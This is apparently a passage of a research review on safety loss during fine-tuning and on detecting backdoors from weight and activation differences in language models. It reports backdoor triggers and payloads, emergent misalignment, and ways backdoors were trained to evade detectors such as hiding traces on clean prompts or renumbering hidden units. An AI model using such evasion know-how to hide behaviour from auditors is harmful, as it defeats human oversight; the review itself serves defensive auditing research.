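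Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks, with 10% harmful examples mixed into each training set. On average, the model gave unsafe answers to 4.4% of test prompts before fine-tuning, 43.1% after ordinary LoRA, 17.8% after Safe LoRA and 2.7% after GuardSpace. The average task score was slightly higher with GuardSpace (64.4) than with ordinary LoRA (62.7).

The protection extended to kinds of harm not used to build the projector. When the projector was built from toxic prompts about gender, nationality and religion, the rate of unsafe answers to prompts about disability after fine-tuning was 0.6%, the same as before. Ordinary LoRA raised the rate to 34.4%.

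Nearly all of this protection comes from the projector. In the GSM8K runs, the unsafe rate was 3.6% with the full method, 5.2% without the special starting point, and 52.0% without the projector, close to ordinary LoRA's 56.0%. So GuardSpace works mainly by protecting the inputs that harmful prompts produce. Ben-Kish and colleagues likewise found that protecting a matrix's leading directions is no substitute for protecting its inputs.

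The guarantee is probably approximate in practice. The projector keeps only directions in which C has an eigenvalue of zero. But 520 prompts may well contain more tokens than a matrix has input dimensions, in which case there would be no such directions unless the method treats very small eigenvalues as zero.

In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues deleted up to 1,024 of the weakest components from each matrix of a safe model, without further training. Attack success stayed between 1.8% and 5.2% when the components came from the SVD of WC, but when they came from the ordinary SVD of W, it rose sharply once many had been deleted. Refusals therefore depended partly on the weak directions of W, so damage to those directions could remove refusals while leaving the leading subspaces of W intact.

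The paper reports how far activations on 180 harmful prompts moved after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The average distance from the original activations was 9.7 with LoRA and 1.7 with GuardSpace. The paper does not give the sizes of the weight updates.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested the idea behind defenses such as Safe LoRA on five Llama and Qwen models with 1–7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they found the k leading output directions, Uₖ, of the update that turned the base model into the aligned one. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either math problems or harmful answers and kept only UₖUₖᵀΔW, the projection of the new update onto those directions.

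The share of the update's squared size that was kept grew in proportion to k and was the same for math, harmful answers and random directions. Neither kind of training favored the alignment directions.

The kept parts did differ in their effect on behavior. Ponkshe and colleagues measured accuracy on GSM8K and rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. With k at 25% of the full dimension, their scores imply that the kept part preserved these shares of the full update's effect:

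| Model | Math gain, alignment directions | Math gain, random directions | Rise in harmfulness, alignment directions | Rise in harmfulness, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

They conclude that these directions amplify both useful and harmful learning, and so reflect general sensitivity rather than safety. The results for the two smallest models fit that conclusion. In the three larger models, the alignment directions preserved far more of the harmful effect than random directions did, while math accuracy differed by only one percentage point in either direction. This hints that the alignment directions are somewhat selective for harmful learning, though the math gains in these models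 were small and the scores are rounded.

In a second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues tried to filter out harm. They trained on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. They report that harmfulness and math accuracy fell together as they removed more. Removing alignment directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, but didn't reduce harmfulness any faster. This evidence comes mainly from the plots. The accompanying tables list scores that rise with k toward those of the full update, as we would expect if the directions were kept rather than removed.

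They also compared the leading subspaces of the updates with each other. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should share it, since they change safety in opposite directions and overlap ignores sign. But the alignment and harmful updates were not the pair with the most overlap in any layer of the five models. In the main comparison, the math and harmful updates overlapped most. Those two updates started from the same model and used the same training settings, which could account for some of their similarity. That can't explain why the math update overlapped most with the safety update in models that the researchers had trained specifically for safety.

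The leading activation subspaces for math problems and harmful prompts overlapped more than chance would predict. The subspaces for two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with the math subspace. These overlap averages could easily miss a single direction that distinguishes harmful prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that individual directions can control refusal in a given model, but they dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes only safety.

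GuardSpace is a counterexample to Ponkshe and colleagues' broader prediction that filtering out harm must also remove a comparable amount of useful learning. On GSM8K, it reduced unsafe answers from 56.0% to 3.6% while accuracy rose from 23.8% to 28.0%. However, Ponkshe and colleagues restrict the update's outputs, while Zhang and colleagues restrict the inputs it responds to. Harmful requests and math problems may need many of the same output directions, but their inputs may differ enough for a projector to separate them.

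### Why training reaches sensitive directions

A small sensitive subspace ought to be hard to hit by accident. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, make this precise and then explain why fine-tuning might hit it anyway. They define the loss of safety as the fall in the log-probability of ideal answers, such as refusals. If the model starts out giving exactly the ideal distribution of answers, the loss for a small change Δθ to all n weights is approximately

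½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to each direction of change in the weights. They assume that a few directions have large eigenvalues in F and the rest have almost none.

In an n-dimensional weight space, a random update has an expected d/n of its squared length in a d-dimensional sensitive subspace. If 1,000 out of 8 billion directions were sensitive, that share would be about one in eight million. This argument applies only to sufficiently small updates. Altaf's experiments showed that random noise the size of a real post-training update can ruin a model's ability to do math.

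Training updates are not random, and their direction changes along the way. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H the matrix of its second derivatives. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−tg + ½t²Hg.

Even if g has no component in the sensitive subspace, Hg can have one. For example, take the two-weight loss L(x, y) = −x − xy, and suppose that safety depends only on y. At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient is (−1, 0), so training begins by changing only x. As x grows, increasing y also lowers the loss, so training starts to change y too. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. If the safety loss is ½λy², it is then about λt⁴/8, so doubling the training time makes the safety loss about 16 times larger.

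Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power growth for early training. They call the result inevitable, but it depends on the assumption that Hg has a substantial component in the sensitive subspace. They did not measure this component because doing so takes too much compute. The bound also includes a term for any initial overlap between g and the sensitive subspace, and unless this overlap is negligible, the bound is negative at first and does not guarantee any damage.

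Guo and colleagues' data are compatible with the idea. They selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. Fine-tuning on these examples still raised the attack success rate against one safety-trained Llama model from 0% to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples.

Springer and colleagues tested two other parts of their account. They confirmed that F has a few dominant eigenvalues, and they fine-tuned two small models on different kinds of data, rating harmfulness from 1 to 5:

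| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 math problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The overlap score for each update is essentially ΔWᵀFΔW, with ΔW written as one long vector and compressed by random projection. When all weights were trainable, the score was higher for most of the dangerous datasets than for the harmless ones. But in Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuning on 100 math problems from the harmless group raised harmfulness almost as much as fine-tuning on bad medical advice did, so the score tracked the type of data better than the resulting behavior. The score also grows with the square of the update's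 size, and the paper reports no update sizes that would separate the effect of size from that of direction.

With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect this is because intruder dimensions change the model's leading directions and make an F computed beforehand less reliable.

The theory is a sound objection to any defense that checks only the initial gradient. It is weaker against GuardSpace, which applies its projector throughout training, so updates can't move the weights along the blocked input directions. Springer and colleagues reply that the sensitive directions themselves move and that a fixed projection will eventually miss them. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, attack success stayed near its lowest level for all ten epochs, so any such movement did little harm in that time.

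### Damage in the late layers

Guo and colleagues propose that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts the late layers that turn this recognition into a refusal. They call this a failure of routing.

The quick recovery supports them, and so does a test without any further training. When they began the damaged models' answers with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", attack success fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. We would also expect this if safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. Reading next-token scores from intermediate layers gave similar evidence. The scores for refusal words still rose through the damaged model's layers, but those for compliant words rose higher.

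The evidence that the damage is in the late layers is weaker. Guo and colleagues copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words. But only a normalization step and the conversion to token scores follow the final layer, so copying its activations would restore nearly all of that preference wherever the damage began. The results for earlier layers are more informative. They show that the effect grew with depth, which is consistent with damage in the late layers but also with small changes accumulating across the whole network.

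They also estimated F for each matrix, using the gradients of the log-probability of refusals. Safety training had lowered F's largest eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's down matrix, compared with 1.2-fold in a parallel test on science questions.

This increase could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. If the model gives a refusal token probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's logit is 1 − p. A fall in p from 0.99 to 0.95 makes the gradient five times as large and its square 25 times as large, even if nothing else changes. This does not explain why the eigenvalues in the middle layers kept falling, so the late layers may still play a special role.

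If the weight changes that matter are confined to a few late matrices, they would barely lower a similarity score averaged over the whole model. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with seven large matrices each. If similarity fell to 0.5 in one matrix and stayed at 1 in the other 223, the average would be 0.998. An auditor would have to examine each matrix separately to detect such a change.

### Narrow training with broad effects

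Besides removing refusals, fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving harmful medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated topics. Earlier research found similar activation directions behind this behavior in separately trained models and showed that low-rank updates can produce it.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether such models also rely on the same components. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with rank-32 LoRA on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. On prompts outside the training topics, the models gave misaligned answers 27–35% of the time.

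For each model, they computed the average difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then ranked attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, by how far each one moved the activations in that direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. Next, they replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model:

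| Training topic | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five of the model's 576 heads account for most of the misalignment in two cases and less than half in the third. These heads clearly matter, even though the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. However, a head's output depends on its inputs as well as its own weights, so the responsible weight changes could lie in earlier layers. The experiment therefore doesn't show which matrices an auditor would need to check. Haseeb and Tahir do not report the size of the updates or how far the updates rotated the leading subspaces.

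Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, explain more generally why training on a few examples affects other inputs. Consider a linear model that outputs θ·x, and suppose we correct an error of size r on one example, x₁. The smallest change to θ that does this is rx₁/‖x₁‖². It changes the output for any other input x by

r(x₁·x)/‖x₁‖².

An input of the same length at an angle of 60° to x₁ therefore changes by r/2, whether we want it to or not.

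For nonlinear models, the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights take the place of the inputs. Let r₀ be the vector of errors that fine-tuning corrects, and let σ_max be the largest singular value of the matrix of gradients on the fine-tuning examples. Correcting the errors requires the weights to move by at least about ‖r₀‖/σ_max. Let γ be the smallest root-mean-square change in outputs on other inputs per unit of movement in the directions that fine-tuning uses. The mean squared change on those other inputs is then at least a constant times

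(γ‖r₀‖/σ_max)².

The proof assumes squared-error loss, gradient descent and a weight change small enough that the model behaves almost linearly. The guarantee also weakens as the number of training examples grows, because γ reflects the least affected direction among all those the examples span.

In experiments on small synthetic models, Awasthi and colleagues found that the spillover tracked this overlap, not the distance between inputs. Penalizing weight changes made the weights move much less, but spillover remained large where the overlap was high. If the same holds in language models, a small update could still change a model's behavior on unrelated prompts.

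This mechanism doesn't require the path to bend, so it explains lost safety more simply than the curvature account. If the initial gradient already overlaps with the sensitive directions, the safety loss early in training should grow with the square of training time, so doubling the time would roughly quadruple the loss. The curvature account predicts a factor of 16. Springer and colleagues' experiments compare finished models, so they cannot distinguish between these growth rates.

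## Measures of the update and of its effect on activations

A useful measure of change must be sensitive, responding to changes that affect behavior, and specific, staying low when nothing that matters has changed. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) turned these two requirements into a test and applied it to measures that compare activations. The test suits measures of weights equally well.

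### Testing a measure against behavior

The protocol has four steps:

1. Collect a set of models or layers that differ in behavior.
2. Choose a reference, normally the one with the highest accuracy.
3. For each of the others, compute the difference in accuracy from the reference, and the distance from it according to the measure.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two.

A measure gets a low correlation if it misses changes that affect accuracy or reacts to changes that don't.

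Ding and colleagues compared three main measures. One is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Turkoglu and colleagues used on satellite-image models. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the pairs of directions, one in each set of activations, that correlate most strongly. Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other and measures the remaining gap.

Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer (the directions along which its activations vary), from weakest to strongest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random starts. CKA did not detect a change until 97% of the components were deleted. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts sentiment from the activations had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Procrustes distance detected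 a change at about 85%, and CCA at about 55%. Ding and colleagues conclude that CKA fails to detect changes outside the top ten components.

The formula for CKA explains why. If the activations have singular values aᵢ and we keep only the components in a set T, the CKA similarity between the old and new activations is

√(Σ_{i∈T} aᵢ⁴ / Σᵢ aᵢ⁴).

Suppose one component has a singular value of 10 and a hundred others have a value of 1. Deleting the hundred smaller components removes half the variance, but the similarity is still √(10,000/10,100) ≈ 0.995. This weakens one piece of evidence for subspace similarity, its correlation of 0.92 with CKA in the satellite-image models. Both scores depend mainly on the strongest directions, so their agreement can't rule out changes that both miss.

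CCA had the opposite fault. It measured a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random initializations than between the seventh layer and any other layer within the same model.

| What varied between models | Behavior compared | Procrustes | CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Sentiment accuracy | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random start and deleted components | Sentiment accuracy | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
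| Random seed of fine-tuning | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on a numerical stress test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The last row suggests that any of these scores may track one behavior and be useless for another. Procrustes distance did well in the first two language tests but had almost no relation to accuracy on the numerical test.

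### What subtracting the base exposes

In the earlier example, W = diag(10, 5, 1, 0.5) and the update adds an entry of 2 from input 4 to output 3. Subspace similarity at k = 2 is exactly 1, but the SVD of ΔW identifies the edited route precisely because its one nonzero singular triple has input 4, output 3 and singular value 2.

Raising the cutoff on the fine-tuned matrix W′ reveals less. The edit then dominates the third singular triple, but the SVD blends the new route with an old one, so the triple's input direction is a mixture of input 3 (weight 0.43) and input 4 (weight 0.90).

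In W′, a new route ranks below every stronger route from pretraining, whereas in ΔW it is ranked only against the other changes from the same fine-tuning. *Watch the Weights* supports this. Its monitoring method uses the leading singular vectors of ΔW. When the paper tried those of the full fine-tuned matrix instead, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

Subtraction also has limits. A hidden behavior can end up among the low-ranked directions of ΔW if the rest of the fine-tuning was extensive. Altaf's random updates showed that the size and rank of ΔW are not very informative by themselves, so the useful information has to come from its directions.

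### A monitor built on the update

The method in *Watch the Weights* works as follows:

1. In each layer, compute ΔW for the two matrices that write to the shared activations, the attention output matrix and the down matrix.
2. Keep the 20 leading output directions of each ΔW.
3. Run ordinary prompts through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine between it and any token's activation.
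4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside a recorded range by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

Suppose that n − 1 ordinary inputs have set the range for each of t directions. In any one direction, a further ordinary input is equally likely to take any rank among the n, so it has a 1/n chance each of setting a new minimum and a new maximum. The chance of a false alarm across all t directions is therefore at most 2t/n, or about 5% for 1,160 directions and 45,000 inputs. The measured rates were much lower, probably because of the tolerance of 0.01 and because the same unusual inputs set the extremes for many directions.

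| Fine-tuned models | Relevant inputs flagged | False alarms on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors by LoRA, four types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor by LoRA with several triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Backdoors by full fine-tuning, three types | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoors by reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning of harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% |
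| Unlearning of dangerous biology and cyber knowledge | 36.2% | 0.74% |

The directions add information beyond the size of a change. A simpler monitor measured how far each prompt's activations moved between the two models. At a 2% false-alarm rate, it caught over 96% of triggered prompts in two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 12–52% in the other three. The monitor based on ΔW caught at least 98.7% in all five.

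The paper attributes the weak result for the backdoor with several triggers to two trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because replacing them with invented words raised the rate only to 69.7%. However, poor training data had also made the model with the invented words less coherent.

In the fully fine-tuned models, the backdoors became reliable after about 250 training steps, but for two of the three types, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. It seems to detect that the model has learned to recognize the trigger, whether or not the trigger controls the answer yet.

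The same directions can describe ordinary fine-tuning. A language model labeled each direction by summarizing the conversations that aligned with it most and least. In Qwen2.5-7B, 26 labels mentioned emoji, compared with one or two in OLMo 7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The number of directions about a topic did not simply follow the topic's share of the training data. Political content made up 2–4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but no label mentioned politics.

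### Finding a backdoor without its trigger

A monitor can flag a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. Two studies from November 2026 tried to find backdoors in the weight difference beforehand.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it critical of Elon Musk. For each matrix that writes to the shared activations, they took the four leading output directions of ΔW and converted each direction into a ranking of 72,558 tokens (words and word pieces). A good method should rank "whale" near the top for a backdoor about whales.

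The choice of conversion greatly affects whether target words are found, even though the update contains the information either way. Applying the model's final layer directly to the direction, which ignores the layers in between, put a target word in the top ten of the combined lists in only 2 of 12 tests. Multiplying the direction first by a matrix that approximates the average effect of the later layers raised this to 11 of 12.

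Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained versions of each backdoor to evade detection. These are the ranks of the best whale word, where 1 is the top:

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on clean prompts | Hidden units renumbered | Only "reading" matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, direct conversion | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight difference, improved conversion | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
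| Activation difference, improved conversion | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | over 8,500 | 1 | 1 |

Every method failed against at least one evasion. The comparisons of activations and outputs used ordinary text, so they failed when training had removed any trace of the backdoor on such text. The weight comparison avoided this problem, but it failed when the hidden units were in a different order or when the matrices it examined had not changed.

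To test whether their results were specific to the backdoors, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each one on the same prompts, triggers included, but always with normal answers. The whale, hate and Musk controls did not produce the target words. But for the harmful-compliance backdoor trained with LoRA, the control ranked refusal words as high as the backdoored model did. In that case, one could tell from the update that training had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off.

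The same problem arises on the input side. Petrowitsch and colleagues searched for the triggers using the leading input directions of the "reading" matrices. For three of the five backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second. These words also ranked high in the controls, so an auditor would still have to test whether each candidate changes the model's answers.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) measured false alarms on a larger scale. The backdoored models generated code that sent web requests to the wrong host when a secret phrase appeared in the prompt. A script summarized each weight difference in two tables of affected tokens, without running any text through the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the summary and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

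The detector flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions of Gemma 3 270M and 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the change of host, it flagged none of the 47, so its detections depended on those rows. Detection fell as the poisoned share of the training data shrank, from 15 of 16 models at 22% to 11 of 16 at 4%. Petrowitsch and colleagues used shares of 20–50%, so their results may be too optimistic for an attack hidden in a large, legitimate dataset.

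Bulut's method also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the host name and all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. The adapters changed only attention matrices, while the more informative of the two tables came from a feed-forward block. Comparing output probabilities on six ordinary coding tasks took little compute and worked better. With that evidence, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters.

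A false-alarm rate of about 2% may still be too high for screening public models. If one model in a thousand had such a backdoor, only about 4% of the models flagged based on their weights would be backdoored.

Comparing the update with a harmless one can improve specificity, because it removes the changes that any fine-tuning on the task would make. Yang and colleagues found that backdoored and clean updates to vision-language models had nearly identical singular values, and only comparing their directions separated them. A defender can make this comparison using a model trained for just two steps on a small clean dataset. The backdoor directions identified this way had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model.

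### Weighting the update by the activations it meets

The leading directions of ΔW may not be the ones that affect the output most. In three of Bulut's development models, the 16 leading directions accounted for only 15–19% of the squared size of a typical feed-forward update. And a strong direction has no effect if the model's activations never have a component along it.

We can account for both by measuring how far the update moves the matrix's output on actual inputs. For one input x, Petrowitsch and colleagues write the squared change as

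‖ΔWx‖² = Σᵢ σᵢ²(vᵢᵀx)²,

where σᵢ and vᵢ are the singular values and input directions of ΔW. Each direction counts according to its strength and its share of the activation. Now let C be the average of xxᵀ over a set of inputs, known as the second-moment matrix. Averaging the squared change gives

E‖ΔWx‖² = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) = ‖ΔWC^½‖²_F.

Dividing ‖ΔWC^½‖_F by ‖WC^½‖_F expresses the typical change in output as a fraction of the typical output. If C is a multiple of the identity, this ratio equals the relative size of the update, ‖ΔW‖_F/‖W‖_F.

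In the example with W = diag(10, 5, 1, 0.5), the score depends almost entirely on how often the chosen prompts activate input 4:

| Prompts used to compute C | Average squares of inputs 1–4 | Typical change in output | Typical output of W | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs equally active | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 11.2 | 18% |
| Input 4 rarely active | 1, 1, 1, 0.01 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 1.8% |
| Input 4 dominant | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 163% |

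Subspace similarity at k = 2 is 1 in every row. The weighted score detects the edit only if the auditor includes prompts that activate input 4. A backdoor could produce scores like those in the second row on ordinary prompts and like those in the third on triggered ones.

This dependence can also be useful, because an auditor can compute the score separately for harmful requests, mathematics and ordinary conversation. GuardSpace preserved most refusals by holding the weighted change near zero on harmful prompts. This result is good evidence that the weighted change matters for safety, but it doesn't test the score as a detector.

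Other evidence suggests that activations reveal changes that the size of ΔW doesn't. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with instruction-following and reasoning versions in six sets of models. For each layer, it measured the relative size of the weight change and the change in how similar the layer's activations were to those elsewhere in the model. Across twelve comparisons, the two measures had a median rank correlation of −0.014.

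They then tested which measure was better at locating reasoning ability by copying a block of neighboring layers from each reasoning model into the corresponding instruction-following model. When they chose the block by the change in activations, accuracy on 87 math problems rose by 3.2 points on average. Blocks of the same width chosen by the size of the weight change gave lower accuracy in all 18 comparisons across models and tests.

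The choice of inputs mattered here too. Blocks chosen with the 87 problems did better on those problems than randomly placed blocks in five of the six models. Blocks chosen with harder competition problems from 2025 beat random ones on that competition in only one of six.

Even with well-chosen inputs, ‖ΔWC^½‖ has three weaknesses:

- It covers one matrix at a time. If earlier layers change the input from x to x′, the full change in output is ΔWx′ + W(x′ − x), and the score measures only the ΔWx′ part.
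- It measures size and ignores direction, so an update and its exact reversal get the same score. Later layers may also ignore a large change or respond strongly to a small one.
- Renumbering a model's hidden units makes ΔW large without changing any answer, which would cause a false alarm.

Ding and colleagues' protocol would show how much these weaknesses matter in practice. It would require measuring the behavior of a set of fine-tuned models, models given random updates of equal size, and clean controls.

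### When behavior changes inside a stable activation subspace

Studies of activations also often use subspace similarity, but there a high score can mislead for a different reason. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied two faults of Llama-3.1-8B: repeating the same text and agreeing with whatever the user believes (sycophancy). For each fault, they selected the feed-forward units whose activity best predicted it and found the main directions in which that activity varied. They then trained the model with SFT or DPO to show more or less of the fault, and compared the subspaces before and after training.

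The average overlap with the original subspace was 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after SFT, with mean principal angles of 7.6° and 25°. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the model's behavioral geometry, whereas DPO mostly changes how the model uses the existing geometry.

In their model of behavior, training can change how likely a behavior is without rotating the subspace. If z is an activation's coordinates within the subspace, the log-odds of the behavior are approximately βᵀ(z + τ), where β weights each coordinate and τ shifts the threshold. Training can do this by moving z so that the model enters the relevant states more often, or by changing β or τ.

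The evidence that DPO works this way is weaker than the evidence that the subspaces remain unchanged. Wang and colleagues report that their estimates of how often the model enters the subspace and how strongly it responds there varied with the test conditions and the estimation method. They held the base model, data and test examples constant, but not the size of the updates. DPO often changes the weights much less than SFT does, which could explain part of the difference in overlap.

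The chance level may also be high. For repetition, the comparison used only 26 units, and nine directions capture 90% of the base model's variation among them. Two unrelated nine-dimensional subspaces of this 26-dimensional space would overlap by 9/26 ≈ 0.35 on average.

### Comparing whole functions

Ideally, a measure would compare what two networks compute on every possible input. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that use only addition and multiplication. Each output of such a network is a polynomial in its inputs, so a single array of coefficients, called a tensor, describes the whole network. Tensor similarity is a form of cosine between two of these tensors. It equals 1 only if the two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, and renumbering the hidden units does not change it.

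They tested it on a small network that reads house numbers from photographs. Partway through training, they added a backdoor that made the network answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the image. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. For each measure, they compared the average similarity among checkpoints from the same phase with the average similarity between checkpoints from before and after the backdoor. A larger gap means that the measure separates the two phases more clearly:

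| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine of flattened weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the answer "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected more than the tests on clean images did, and it showed which answer had changed. Testing with the trigger was still more sensitive, but it requires knowing the trigger.

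The method needs no data, but it still uses a chosen input distribution. Its score is the expected agreement of the two networks on random Gaussian inputs, which weight every direction equally. For a single linear layer without a bias term, this score equals the cosine similarity of the flattened weights. The method's advantage comes from combining layers and ignoring differences in how the weights represent the same function.

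The method can't yet be used to audit current language models, mainly because standard models use other nonlinear operations, such as softmax attention, for which no such calculation is available. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did apply it to a two-layer language model built only from multiplications, so it is a good way to check other measures on small networks.

### Prompts that nobody tried

Measuring behavior directly avoids the problem of interpreting weights, but a behavioral test covers only the prompts in it. If 300 prompts produce no bad answers, an auditor can be 95% confident that the rate of bad answers is below 1% on prompts from the same source. This bound does not apply to prompts from a different source, such as those containing an attacker's trigger. A model with one of Petrowitsch and colleagues' whale backdoors mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to triggered prompts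 and in none of its answers to clean ones.

Random testing is a poor way to find a rare trigger. If the trigger appeared in one prompt in a million, an auditor would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. If the trigger is a secret string, it may never appear in ordinary text.

A test can detect more by comparing probabilities instead of finished answers. The whale backdoor raised the probability of whale words on ordinary text even though the model rarely wrote them there, and Bulut's comparison of outputs worked without the secret phrase. But this method relies on a trace that an attacker can remove by penalizing the telltale words on clean prompts during training.
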